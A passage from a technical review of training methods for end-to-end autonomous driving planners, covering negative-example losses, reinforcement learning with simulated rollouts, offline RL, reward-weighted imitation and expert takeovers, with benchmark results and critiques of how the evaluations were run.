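DriveDPO can reject only mistakes that are among its candidate paths. *Beyond Imitation* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to generate unsafe paths that are close to the expert's, and uses a sampling method that keeps it from repeating the same kind of mistake. The paper's system, BeyondDrive, then pulls the policy's path towards the expert's and pushes it away from the generated ones.

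They applied this to Latent TransFuser, a planner that outputs a single path, and report a PDMS of 89.7. Shang and colleagues report 83.8 for the same planner after ordinary imitation. The two figures come from different teams, so some of the improvement may be due to other differences in training.

NegWAM takes its negative examples from a fixed list instead. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) applies the method to a world-action model, a network that predicts both what the camera will see next and where the car should go. The model started as a general video generator with 5 billion parameters. It couldn't supply useful mistakes itself, because eight paths it generated for the same scene differed by only 2 centimetres on average.

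The method compares about 16,000 standard paths with the expert's path in every training scene. It keeps as negatives those that score zero on EPDMS and average at least 0.3 metres but less than 1 metre from the expert's path. About 86 percent of the training examples had at least one such negative, and the median distance was 0.80 metres. The method treats the expert as correct. It still imitates the recorded path and never uses a negative within 0.3 metres of it, so it isn't designed to remove the driver's own faults.

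The repulsion loss for each negative is

max(0, 0.9a − d)

where a is the negative's distance from the expert's path and d is its distance from the policy's path. A negative 0.8 metres from the expert affects only predictions within 0.72 metres of it. If the negative lies to the expert's right, this has the following effect on paths that run parallel to the expert's:

| Policy's path | Distance from the negative | Repulsion loss |
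|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m right of the expert's | 0.5 m | 0.22 |
| Same as the expert's | 0.8 m | 0 |
| 0.3 m left of the expert's | 1.1 m | 0 |

Ordinary imitation would penalise deviations to the left and right equally. The repulsion term adds a penalty only on the dangerous side, starting 8 centimetres from the expert's path. This penalty can't fall below zero, so training can't keep reducing it without limit.

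The margin has to vary with the negative's distance from the expert. If it were always 0.72 metres, a negative only 0.4 metres away would give the expert's path a loss of 0.32, and the repulsion would work against the imitation. Setting the margin to 0.9 times each negative's distance prevents this.

The planner creates a path by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the program estimates the finished path from a partly noisy one and uses this estimate to calculate the repulsion. It gives the repulsion less weight when there is more noise, because the estimate is then less reliable.

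NegWAM also trains the model to judge whether a path suits a scene. During training, the network receives the expert's path and the negatives as extra inputs, called rider tokens. Each token can draw on the current camera image, and the network learns to give the expert's path the highest score. This changes the parts of the network that interpret the scene, whereas the repulsion acts only on the output path. The researchers remove the rider tokens after training, so planning time stays almost the same, at about 0.88 seconds per path.

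### What the near misses improved

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on navhard, a set of difficult scenes in NAVSIM v2. All versions started from the same trained model.

| Further training | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7 |
| More imitation | 38.2 |
| Imitation and riders | 38.8 |
| Imitation and repulsion | 39.1 |
| Imitation, riders and repulsion | 40.4 |

Further imitation accounts for 0.5 of the 2.7 points, which leaves 2.2 for the negative examples. The two parts together also gained more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.6 and 0.9. The team adapted BeyondDrive to the same model, keeping its original negatives, and it scored 38.8.

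The true gain may be smaller. NAVSIM v2 has no separate set of scenes for choosing the training settings, so the researchers compared settings on navhard itself. The reported 40.4 is the best of seven results. The other six, each with one setting changed, range from 39.0 to 39.8 and average 39.3. All six beat the 38.2 from more imitation, but by only 1.1 points on average. The researchers also used EPDMS both to select the negatives and to score the model, so training and testing shared the same definition of a mistake.

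NegWAM improved on DriveWAM mainly by staying on the road. DriveWAM is the earlier model whose training method NegWAM builds on, and it also scored 37.7. In the real scenes of navhard, the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 88.7 to 94.4, while the score for avoiding collisions fell from 96.8 to 96.6. In the generated scenes that follow them, the drivable-area score rose from 75.8 to 78.0 and the collision-avoidance score fell from 79.5 to 79.2. The same happened on navtest, the benchmark's set of more ordinary scenes, where the overall score rose from 92.2 to 93.3.

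The differences in collisions are too small to show that NegWAM made them more likely, but there is no sign that it prevented any. One possible reason is that whether two cars collide depends on timing and relative speed as well as distance, whereas the edge of the road is fixed, so a path's distance from it is a good measure of danger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that average distance measures geometric closeness, not the risk of an interaction. They also give all failures the same label, whether the car clips a verge or hits a pedestrian.

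A separate scorer that checks paths while the car is driving can have a much larger effect. Another model in the same comparison, DriveFuture, scored 34.6 on navhard without a scorer and 55.5 with one. A scorer can reject bad paths without the policy being trained to avoid them, but the car has to run it alongside the policy.

The team also ran closed-loop tests of NegWAM in HUGSIM, a photo-realistic simulator that the model had not been trained on. The main score combines route completion with collisions, road keeping, time to collision and comfort.

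| Difficulty | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

The whole improvement came from the easy scenarios, which is disappointing for a method meant to make driving safer in dangerous situations. In the extreme scenarios, the share of the route that the car completed also fell, from 30.2 to 26.1 percent. UniAD, an imitation-trained planner from 2023, scored 29.5 in the medium scenarios, 27.3 in the hard ones and 14.3 in the extreme ones, well ahead of both newer models in the first two.

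In one failure that Zhang and colleagues describe, a car had stopped ahead and the expert overtook it on the left. DriveWAM slowed down behind the car, but NegWAM continued straight and hit it. A straight path into the stopped car was probably more than a metre from the expert's path on average. If so, it was outside the range from which NegWAM takes its negatives, and repulsion from those negatives could not have taught the model to avoid that path.

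## The case for rewards and penalties in simulation

Unlike NegWAM, which could learn only from mistakes on its list, reinforcement learning (RL) needs no list. The policy drives in a simulator, a program scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. For example, if a policy reacts badly to its own earlier swerve, the fault appears only when the policy drives, and no recording of a good driver contains it.

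DAgger also trains a policy on situations it has reached itself, but an expert has to supply the right action for each one. With RL, a scoring program only has to detect bad results. Supporters of RL also argue that training on a score can keep improving a policy after it has overtaken its demonstrators, whereas imitation only trains it to do what the expert would do.

### Rollout, score, update

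Most developers start from an imitation-trained policy, because an untrained one crashes too often to learn quickly. They then repeat three steps:

1. The policy drives through a scene, picking its actions at random according to its own probabilities. The resulting drive is a rollout.
2. A program gives the rollout a score, or reward, for example by adding points for progress and deducting them for collisions.
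3. Training adjusts the policy so that rollouts with better scores become more likely.

Yang and colleagues give a general objective for this kind of training. With the usual penalty for leaving the starting policy, it is

maximise over θ:  E[R(τ)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R(τ) is the reward for rollout τ, and E is the average over the policy's own rollouts. As in DPO, π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) over the same rollouts. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises it.

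Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers also use for language models, samples several paths for the same situation and updates the policy by comparing each path's score with the group's average. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a policy approaching a stop sign has four options, and the program happens to sample each once.

| Path | Score | Score minus average | Probability before | Probability after |
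|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the line | 0.9 | +0.5 | 10% | 17.5% |
| Stops a metre too late | 0.5 | +0.1 | 20% | 23.4% |
| Rolls through at 5 mph | 0.2 | −0.2 | 60% | 52.0% |
| Rolls and nearly hits a crossing car | 0.0 | −0.4 | 10% | 7.1% |

The average score is 0.4. Each path's score minus this average is its advantage, A, which determines the direction and strength of the update. In this example, one large training step multiplies each path's probability by eᴬ, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100 percent. Both rolling paths receive negative feedback because their scores, though not negative, are below average.

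The feedback on each path depends on the other paths in its group. If all four paths rolled through the stop sign in the same way, they would get the same score and the policy would learn nothing. If one rolled through harmlessly and the other three nearly hit someone, the harmless roll would score above average and become more likely. A policy that stops at 0.5 percent of stop signs produces at least one stop in only 2 percent of groups of four, and in 27 percent of groups of 64. A graded score would help, because a car that crosses the line at 4 mph would then score slightly higher than one that crosses it at 5 mph.

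Lowering the probability of a bad path has no natural stopping point, as with the reversed losses of earlier methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common RL method, therefore clips each update. If the clipping limit is 20 percent, PPO stops penalising an action with a negative advantage once the action's probability has fallen by 20 percent in that round.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) gives a gentler formula for GRPO, in which every path has a positive weight proportional to e^(βA). With β = 1, the weights in the example would be 0.39, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.16. The policy still learns from the near-collision, but less than from the other paths, and bad paths become less likely because better ones become more likely. So a developer can use RL without negative feedback in the strict sense.

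### Why the old habit may survive

The KL penalty stops the policy from forgetting how to drive while it pursues the reward, but it protects bad habits as well. For a fixed reward, the best policy under the objective gives each rollout a probability proportional to

π_ref(τ) × e^(R(τ)/λ)

If stopping earns ΔR more reward than rolling, the ratio of stops to rolls grows by a factor of e^(ΔR/λ). Raising the share of stops from 0.5 percent to 90 percent requires a factor of 1,791, as it did with reweighting, so ΔR must be about 7.5λ. At λ = 0.1, a difference of 0.75 points is enough, but at λ = 1 the same difference would raise the share of stops only to about 1 percent.

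A reward that doesn't cover stop signs does nothing to discourage rolling through them. In a 2026 guide to its training software, NVIDIA suggests a simple first reward: 1 times the progress made, minus 10 for a collision, minus 5 for leaving the road and minus 0.01 times the distance from the recorded path. A car that stops at an empty intersection loses time and falls behind a human who rolled through, so this reward would, if anything, favour rolling. NVIDIA advises developers to get training running reliably and then add terms for the failures they observe, which here would include a stop-sign term.

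### Tracing a collision back to its cause

With takeovers, developers have to choose how many seconds of driving to blame. Many RL methods instead estimate which driving was to blame, using a second network that predicts the total future reward from each situation. Suppose a car approaching a stationary queue will lose one point if it crashes. In this invented example, the network predicts −0.1 at first, −0.2 half a second later and −0.9 after another half second, and then the car hits the queue.

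With no discount on later rewards, the first action lowered the expected reward by 0.1, the second by 0.7 and the third by 0.1. Most of the blame goes to the second action, when the car could still have braked but didn't. The method can also assign some blame to earlier actions. For this to work, the prediction network has to be accurate, and it learns from the policy's own crashes.

### Does RL prevent collisions?

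Waymo provided early evidence on a large scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their policy received the positions of other road users instead of camera images. The reward for keeping clear of other vehicles was

min(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest one. A car 0.4 metres away lost 0.6 points, and a car with at least a metre to spare lost nothing. A similar term covered the edge of the road. Everything else, including traffic rules, had to come from imitation, which the team combined with RL in a single objective.

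A classifier identified the scenes in which one of Waymo's planners would probably have had a collision or a near miss. All the policies in this table trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
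| Imitation while driving in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, combining imitation with rewards led to 55 percent fewer failures than plain imitation. A method without rewards, which lets the policy drive in simulation and trains it to resemble the human, achieved about half of that improvement. Over all scenes, this method did at least as well as the combination and got further along the route. The results therefore support using rewards where demonstrations are scarce and the danger is high, but not replacing imitation with them. A small reward for progress made the car travel clearly further with little loss of safety, but a large one made it drive worse.

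The graded penalties also led to fewer failures than simply deducting one point for each collision or road departure. This fits the reasoning about the rolling stop, since graded penalties can give two paths different scores even when both avoid a collision or both end in one.

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a camera-based policy in reconstructions of real streets made with 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents a filmed scene as many small translucent blobs so that a computer can show it from new positions. The policy first learned from 2,000 hours of human driving. It then practised in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of dense traffic, with penalties for hitting anything and for straying too far from the human's path or direction. The researchers alternated RL with further imitation and tested the policy in 337 other scenes.

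| RL steps per imitation step | Collision rate | Deviation from the human path (imitation only = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 1.08 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.36 |
| RL only | 14.3% | 1.45 |

The best mixture reduced collisions by about 60 percent compared with imitation alone. The often-quoted threefold reduction is a comparison with other imitation-trained models. The team seems to have chosen the four-to-one ratio on the same 337 scenes that it used for the final result, so some of that ratio's lead over the others may be luck. But all the versions with RL did clearly better than imitation alone.

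This success depended on more than penalties. A penalty for a collision makes the policy less likely to repeat its action, but doesn't indicate whether it should have braked or steered. Gao and colleagues added terms that shifted probability towards slowing down if the collision was ahead, and towards steering right if an obstacle was on the left. Without these terms, the collision rate was 24.9 percent, no better than with imitation only. With these terms but without the standard RL update, it was 18.7 percent. The policy needed both the extra terms and the RL update. The extra terms are close to corrective feedback because they indicate which actions would have been better.

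*Alpamayo-R1* provides a cleaner test of a safety reward. NVIDIA's model writes a short explanation of its driving decision before planning a path. The researchers used three rewards. The first was a large language model's grade of the explanation, from 0 to 5. The second came from a program that checked whether the explanation matched the planned path. The third penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human's path. The researchers ran the comparison on a 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model.

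| Training | Distance from the human path | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 2.12 m | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for the explanation | 2.19 m | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for explanation and match | 1.92 m | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The reward for the path reduced close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 percent and barely changed the other measures. With only the first reward, which scored the explanations but not whether the model followed them, the model wrote better explanations but followed them less often. These figures describe plans for recorded clips, so they don't show how the model would handle the consequences of its own driving. The paper's best-known closed-loop result, 35 percent fewer departures from the road, comes from training on written explanations, not from RL.

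### Driving better than the demonstrators

If a policy can outperform its demonstrators, it might not need them. *DriveZero* (2026), from the electric-car division of the Chinese company Xiaomi, tested this idea. Its driving teacher, DriveRL, began with random weights and learned entirely by RL. Recordings from nuPlan supplied only the starting situations, the other traffic and the places the car should reach. The teacher received exact information about the scene instead of camera images.

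Some serious events, such as collisions, ended a rollout with a penalty. At every other step, the program multiplied together six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, rule compliance and comfort. A zero on any score meant the policy earned nothing for that step, so it couldn't make up for dangerous driving with a smooth ride.

On nuPlan's main set of 1,118 test scenarios, the teacher scored 95.16 out of 100, compared with 93.53 for the recorded human driving. On a harder set, it scored 89.97 compared with 85.96. In both tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The teacher's lead was much larger when other cars reacted, 94.25 to 80.32 on the main set, but that comparison is unfair to the human because a recorded drive can't respond to other cars as a real driver would.

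The team had the teacher plan a path for each of about 100,000 recorded moments, then trained a second network, the student, to produce the same paths from camera images. The student is therefore an imitation-learned policy, though it imitates the teacher instead of a human driver. It proposes 64 paths and picks one using a scorer that the team trained on the rules of the NAVSIM benchmark. This table compares the student with the human drivers on the benchmark's first version.

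| | Human driver | Student | Student with extra simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 100 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.1 | 92.5 |
| Overall (PDMS) | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.3 |

Xiaomi reports that the version with extra scenes is the first end-to-end model to beat the human driver on this benchmark. It scored higher overall because it made more progress, but it scored lower than the human in all three safety categories. The comparison exaggerates the safety gap, because the other vehicles repeat the movements they made around that human. Even so, the result hardly shows that the model drives better in a way a passenger would care about. In the team's examples, the human hesitates or waits although the road looks clear, and the model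 drives on. Some of those human drivers may have been waiting for a reason the score ignores, such as a stop sign.

In a separate comparison, the team used a student with a smaller image network. It scored 93.92 after training on the human paths, slightly more than the 93.61 it reached with the teacher's paths. The teacher's paths gave a better score, 94.41, only when the researchers gave the teacher additional destinations for the same scene, so that one recorded moment produced several examples, such as going straight on and turning. The human recordings could not provide these extra examples because each scene was driven only once. For this student, the main benefit of RL was a teacher that could demonstrate any manoeuvre on request, which is also a way of collecting more good driving.

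### Rewards without a simulator

Offline RL applies rewards to recorded driving and needs no new rollouts. A program scores what each driver did, and a network learns to predict the total future reward Q for an action in a given situation. Training shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q. This suits data of mixed quality, because the choice depends on how well an action turned out, not on how many drivers chose it. In the example with one million stop signs, 5,000 full stops would be plenty to estimate their average score. If the reward favoured stopping, the policy could learn to stop even though 99.5 percent of the drivers rolled through.

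Offline reinforcement learning can't try an action to see what happens. The network assigns values to actions that no driver tried, and those values are guesses. Suppose 20 such actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 estimates will then be about 1.9 on average. A policy that takes the action with the highest estimate would choose it over a familiar action that is really worth 1. In simulation, the policy would take that action and the result would soon correct the estimate, but recordings can't provide that correction. As Lu and colleagues note, some offline methods therefore include an imitation term, which keeps the policy close to actions that drivers took. That term also preserves faults that almost all drivers share.

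With or without a simulator, developers have to decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress. Take the weights from NVIDIA's sample reward and suppose that progress runs from 0 at the start of the route to 1 at the end. A manoeuvre that adds a 1 percent risk of collision then lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points, so it raises the total if it gets the car more than a tenth of the route further. Few people would accept that trade-off on the road. A collision penalty of 1,000 points would rule it out, but the policy might then learn to stay parked. Imitation learning takes the balance between risk and progress from human drivers, so nobody has to specify it.

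### Simulated traffic

In many of these simulators, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so their behaviour is realistic only while the policy drives like the recorded human driver. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined policy and found 15 in which another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. For closed-loop imitation, the number was 6 out of 40. Part of the combined policy's failure rate was therefore an artefact of the test, but the policy had also trained in the same kind of traffic.

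Replayed traffic could teach a car to roll through stop signs. If the policy stops where the human driver rolled through, it falls several metres behind the recorded position, and a replayed vehicle that was following closely will drive into it. After a collision from behind, RAD's training would make the policy more likely to accelerate. No experiment here has tested this case, but a developer who adds a reward for full stops should check how the cars behind behave.

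In about half of Xiaomi's training scenes, the other cars follow simple rules, such as braking for the vehicle in front. These cars don't drive into a stopped car, but a policy may learn from them that it can cut in because everyone else will brake. For use on real roads, the team therefore also let the policy control some of the other vehicles. On nuPlan this brought little benefit, which the researchers attributed to the benchmark's own rule-based traffic.

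RAD's reconstructed camera images are weakest for pedestrians, in low light and from positions that the original cameras never covered. The program ends a rollout as soon as the car collides or strays too far, because the images become unreliable. The policy therefore can't practise recovering from a large swerve, which is one of the main reasons for using RL. NVIDIA's simulator has a similar limit, and the tests of *Alpamayo-R1* left out events that happened more than 4 metres from the recorded path.

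Xiaomi avoided the rendering problem by training its teacher without images and its student on real ones. But the student never drove during training, so it could again suffer from distribution shift. In closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, the student scored 39.4, or 46.6 with the extra simulated scenes, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier model. These results suggest the shift was manageable. These scores can't be compared directly with NegWAM's 30.6, because the two papers report quite different results for the same older planner, UniAD.

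### Computing power and human-like driving

DriveRL trained on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours, with 196,608 simulated worlds running at once. If every world ran for its full length in every round, the policy trained on about 2.9 million hours of driving, roughly six times as much as Waymo used in its scaling study. The simulation could run this fast because it produced no images and the policy had only 5.7 million parameters. Each rollout takes far more computation with a large camera-based model. NVIDIA considered running RL on all of Alpamayo's training data to require too much computation, so it selected the examples where the model's preferences disagreed most with the rewards and added a similar number at random.

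The software for this work is still new. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced AlpaGym, which trains a policy on its own drives in reconstructed scenes and uses GRPO by default. Its developers say it is in early development. It supports a model with 10 billion parameters, which doesn't fit on a single graphics processor. NVIDIA's guide explains how to run the training with AlpaGym but gives no results that show better driving.

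RL can also make a car unpleasant to ride in and hard for others to predict. Waymo's policy trained only by RL swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene it slowed in the middle of an intersection, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Imitation removed much but not all of this behaviour. RAD's best version still had 14 percent more longitudinal jerk, meaning sudden changes in acceleration and braking, than the version trained only by imitation.

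There is little evidence from real roads. Xiaomi's team reports that it has installed DriveRL in a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city street, but it gives no figures for distance, interventions or collisions. The demonstration car also used separate systems to detect objects and map the road, so it didn't test the camera-based student that had matched the human score.

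## Can good examples alone remove a bad habit?

A policy's probabilities add up to 100 percent, so if training makes full stops more likely, rolling stops must become less likely, even if nobody marks them as wrong. Enough weight on good examples should therefore remove any habit, provided that there is a single recorded situation and the network can fit any set of probabilities. Real policies often don't meet those conditions.

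### Weights and rewards

Take one situation in which drivers chose action a in a share μ(a) of the recordings, and give each of those recordings a weight w(a). Weighted imitation maximises

Σ μ(a) w(a) log π(a)

At the best fit, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. The ratio μ(a)w(a)/π(a) is then the same for every action, so

π(a) ∝ μ(a) × w(a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". RL with a KL penalty of strength λ, as described earlier, multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward r(a). If the starting policy has copied the recordings exactly, this gives

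π(a) ∝ μ(a) × e^(r(a)/λ)

The two policies are identical if w(a) = e^(r(a)/λ). *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used this result to build an RL method that trains the policy only by imitation, with more weight on actions that received higher rewards.

In the example with 5,000 full stops among a million approaches, the weights calculated earlier correspond to these rewards:

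| Weight of each full stop | Reward advantage over rolling | Share of full stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 199 | 5.3λ | 50% |
| 1,791 | 7.5λ | 90% |
| 19,701 | 9.9λ | 99% |

Only the difference in reward matters, so a bonus for stopping and an equal penalty for rolling through produce the same policy. Filtering gives rolling stops a weight of zero, which corresponds to an infinite penalty. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise treats removing bad examples as reward-weighted imitation. According to the paper, training remains stable because the objective has an upper limit, which a reversed loss lacks.

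Peng and colleagues cap the weights, because very large ones can destabilise training. With a cap of 100 in the stop-sign example, full stops would make up only 33 percent of the total weight, so a policy that always takes its most probable option would still roll through every time.

### When nobody recorded the right action

If μ(a) is zero, meaning the action never appears in the data, no weight can make it more likely. For example, if no driver ever stopped at an empty intersection with a stop sign, filtering out the failures to stop would remove every example of such intersections, and reweighting would have no full stops to strengthen. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that imitating only successful examples raises a lower bound on the expected reward, but the proof assumes that the policy never takes an action missing from the original data.

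The RL formula also multiplies by a starting probability, but in practice this is the probability the network already assigns, which needn't be zero. A policy that has learned from stops elsewhere might stop at an empty intersection 0.1 percent of the time. It would then have a 63 percent chance of stopping at least once in 1,000 simulated attempts, and a reward could reinforce that stop.

Rejecting bad actions achieves little if the policy very rarely produces the right one. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a test in which a program sampled ten paths from a driving policy, discarded those that led to a collision and chose the remaining path that made the most progress. This prevented few collisions, because the ten paths tended to lie close to the same unsafe action. In such cases, a better action has to come from elsewhere, such as a human takeover or an expert program.

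Bad recordings can still be useful when there are no good ones. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) presents a method for training on unwanted outcomes alone by making them less likely. A developer with a million rolling stops and no full ones could train on them this way, whereas a filter would delete them all. But the recordings wouldn't show the policy what to do instead.

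RL often works better than direct imitation, even though it cannot create information that the data and the reward don't contain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examined several explanations for this in the fine-tuning of large models, and found most support for the idea that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Training can then learn a simple judge from the data and search for a policy that satisfies it. For example, a program can judge whether a car stopped at a stop sign by checking the speed record, but a policy has to find the sign in a camera image and brake in time.

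### When the policy creates the situation

Both formulas describe the best policy for a given situation. Peng and colleagues assume that the new policy will meet roughly the same situations as the old one, which lets them train on recordings. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a situation that never occurs in the data, the new policy's behaviour affects neither the objective nor the KL limit, so the solution can leave it unchanged. For example, if the policy drifts onto a verge that no recorded driver touched, no weighting of the recordings will teach it to return.

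Good examples can still correct such a fault if an expert supplies them where the policy goes wrong, as in DAgger. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, measured how much the location of the examples matters. They trained three versions of each of two camera-based models, LTFv6 and VaVAM, for two passes through 1,669 reconstructed street scenes. The first version imitated the recorded human drives. The second drove for itself, but a program led it back to the human's path whenever its plan strayed more than 3 metres. The third drove freely and imitated the path that a teacher program would have taken from wherever the car was.

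The table shows the results in 441 other scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise, the score depends on the car's progress.

| Further training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Imitating the human recordings | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Returning to the human's path | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| Imitating the teacher | 41.8% | 37.1% |

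Imitating the recordings cut the average distance between LTFv6's plans and the human's from 4.34 to 0.60 metres, but halved its driving score. VaVAM improved with the same data, which the researchers attribute to its adapting to the simulator's images and scenes. The teacher's lead over the second method is less certain, because the team could reproduce only part of that method, and its recovery paths came from hand-written rules and were often unsafe.

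The camera-based models learned only from good examples, but their teacher had learned from penalties. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that used no images and deducted points for collisions and for leaving the road. The drive continued after a mistake and the simulator kept deducting points, so the teacher also learned to recover.

Da Col and colleagues also compared imitating the teacher with direct RL, using simpler policies that received a map and the positions of other road users. Both versions started from the same imitation-trained policy.

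| Training | Scene score | Distance per infraction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human drivers | 68.2% | 0.25 km |
| Then imitating the teacher | 93.0% | 2.86 km |
| Then RL | 93.9% | 3.47 km |

The version that imitated the teacher needed 6,800 simulated drives to reach 95 percent of the teacher's score, compared with 6.2 million for RL. The teacher had needed 22 million, but these took little compute because they involved no images, and several policies can share one teacher. The RL version committed about a fifth fewer infractions per kilometre than the imitating version. It also had a lower rate than the teacher, which averaged 3.17 km per infraction.

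A policy that copies a teacher also copies the teacher's faults. In one study, a teacher with a scene score of 97.4 percent, higher than another teacher's, accelerated and braked much more abruptly than a human does. The policy that learned from it drove just as abruptly.

### When the network cannot fit the examples

The formulas also assume that the network can give every action the right probability. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right, but the policy describes the car's sideways position with a single bell curve. The best fit is centred on the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The policy's most probable path leads straight into the obstacle, and 38 percent of its paths pass within 1 metre of the obstacle's centre.

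When some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that predicts steering as a curve with a single peak can place that peak in the middle and drive into the obstacle. No driver did this, so there is no bad example to filter out. A collision penalty would push the peak to one side. A developer could also delete all the passes on the right, although they were good driving, or use a network that can represent two separate peaks. Many current planners avoid this problem by choosing from a long list of paths.

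Even a flexible network has limited capacity, and the weights affect how it divides that capacity between situations. Suppose λ is 1, every action on a quiet motorway earns 5 points and a full stop at a junction earns 1. Each motorway example would get a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the full stop would get about 2.7. Peng and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward in each situation before calculating the weights. This changes all the weights in a situation by the same factor, so it has no effect on the exact formula, but it was crucial in their experiments.

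Driving tests also suggest that negative examples can reduce some of the errors that remain after imitation. In NegWAM's control run, for instance, further imitation produced only a small part of the improvement.

### TakeAD's test of both methods

TakeAD, the takeover method from Liu and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison. Their policy receives images from six cameras and has two outputs. The first chooses one of 4,096 paths, and the second directly sets the throttle, brake and steering. The car averages the throttle and steering from both outputs and uses the stronger of the two braking values.

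After ordinary imitation learning, the policy drove in CARLA in the types of scenario where it had scored below 60. PDM-Lite, used in place of the human, took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed too much from the policy's. The researchers discarded takeovers in which PDM-Lite drove badly, which left 8,596 training examples in the first round.

Each round of correction had two stages. In the first, the policy imitated the expert's actions, mixed with the original demonstrations. In the second, it trained on preference pairs from the latest takeovers. The expert's action was the preferred one, and the policy's own most probable action was the rejected one. The loss comes from a variant of DPO that needs no reference model:

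log(1 + e^(γ − βΔ)) − log(1 + e^γ)

Here Δ = log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), and both β and γ are 0.1. If the policy gives the expert's braking a probability of 0.2 and its own choice of holding speed 0.6, Δ is −1.1 and the loss is 0.059. Once braking becomes the policy's most probable action, the preferred and rejected actions are the same, so the loss is zero and training stops adjusting the policy in that situation.

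The team tested each version on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive.

| Training | Driving Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Imitated takeovers only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preference training only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both, one round | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Both, four rounds | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that imitation makes the expert's actions more likely but does not suppress unwanted ones. They think preference training alone had a limited effect because the original policy lacked the skills to handle these situations, which it could gain by imitating the expert first.

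The results only weakly support this explanation. The Driving Scores of the two single methods differ by 0.20 points. Preference training's success rate was 3.36 percentage points higher, a difference of about seven routes. The paper reports one result for each version and does not report how much results vary between training runs.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of good examples from the effect of bad ones. Each preference pair contains the expert's action, so both versions learned what the expert did. None of the versions learned only from the policy's mistakes.

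The two stages also differed in the amount of training. The imitation stage took 15 hours and made one pass through the takeovers and the much larger set of demonstrations. The preference stage took 3 hours and made ten passes through the takeovers alone, with a much lower learning rate. Some of the improvement in the success rate could therefore come from concentrating on the takeovers rather than from the preference loss. The team could have checked this by training a version to imitate the takeovers alone for ten passes.

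The explanation is also more plausible for the path output than for the direct controls. The path output has a separate probability for each path, so a good path can become more likely while a bad one stays as likely as before. The probabilities for throttle, brake and steering each add up to 100 percent, so imitation can't make the expert's action more likely without making the alternatives less likely. Yet when the researchers applied both stages to only one output, correcting the direct controls worked slightly better, with a Driving Score of 65.19 compared with 64.36 for the path output. They attribute this to the smaller number of possible actions and the short duration of the takeovers.

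The case for using both stages is stronger. Together they produced the best scores on both measures, although that version also trained the longest. Over four rounds, the success rate rose from 13.33 to 35.56 percent in overtaking scenarios and from 36.67 to 56.67 percent in emergency braking. The policy stopped improving after the fourth round, which the researchers attribute to the underlying model. PDM-Lite, which gets exact information from the simulator, succeeded on 83.49 percent of the routes.

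### The car that stayed stopped

The inertia problem persisted with TakeAD, especially at traffic lights, so the team added a rule. If the car stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead, the rule applied 70 percent throttle for one second.

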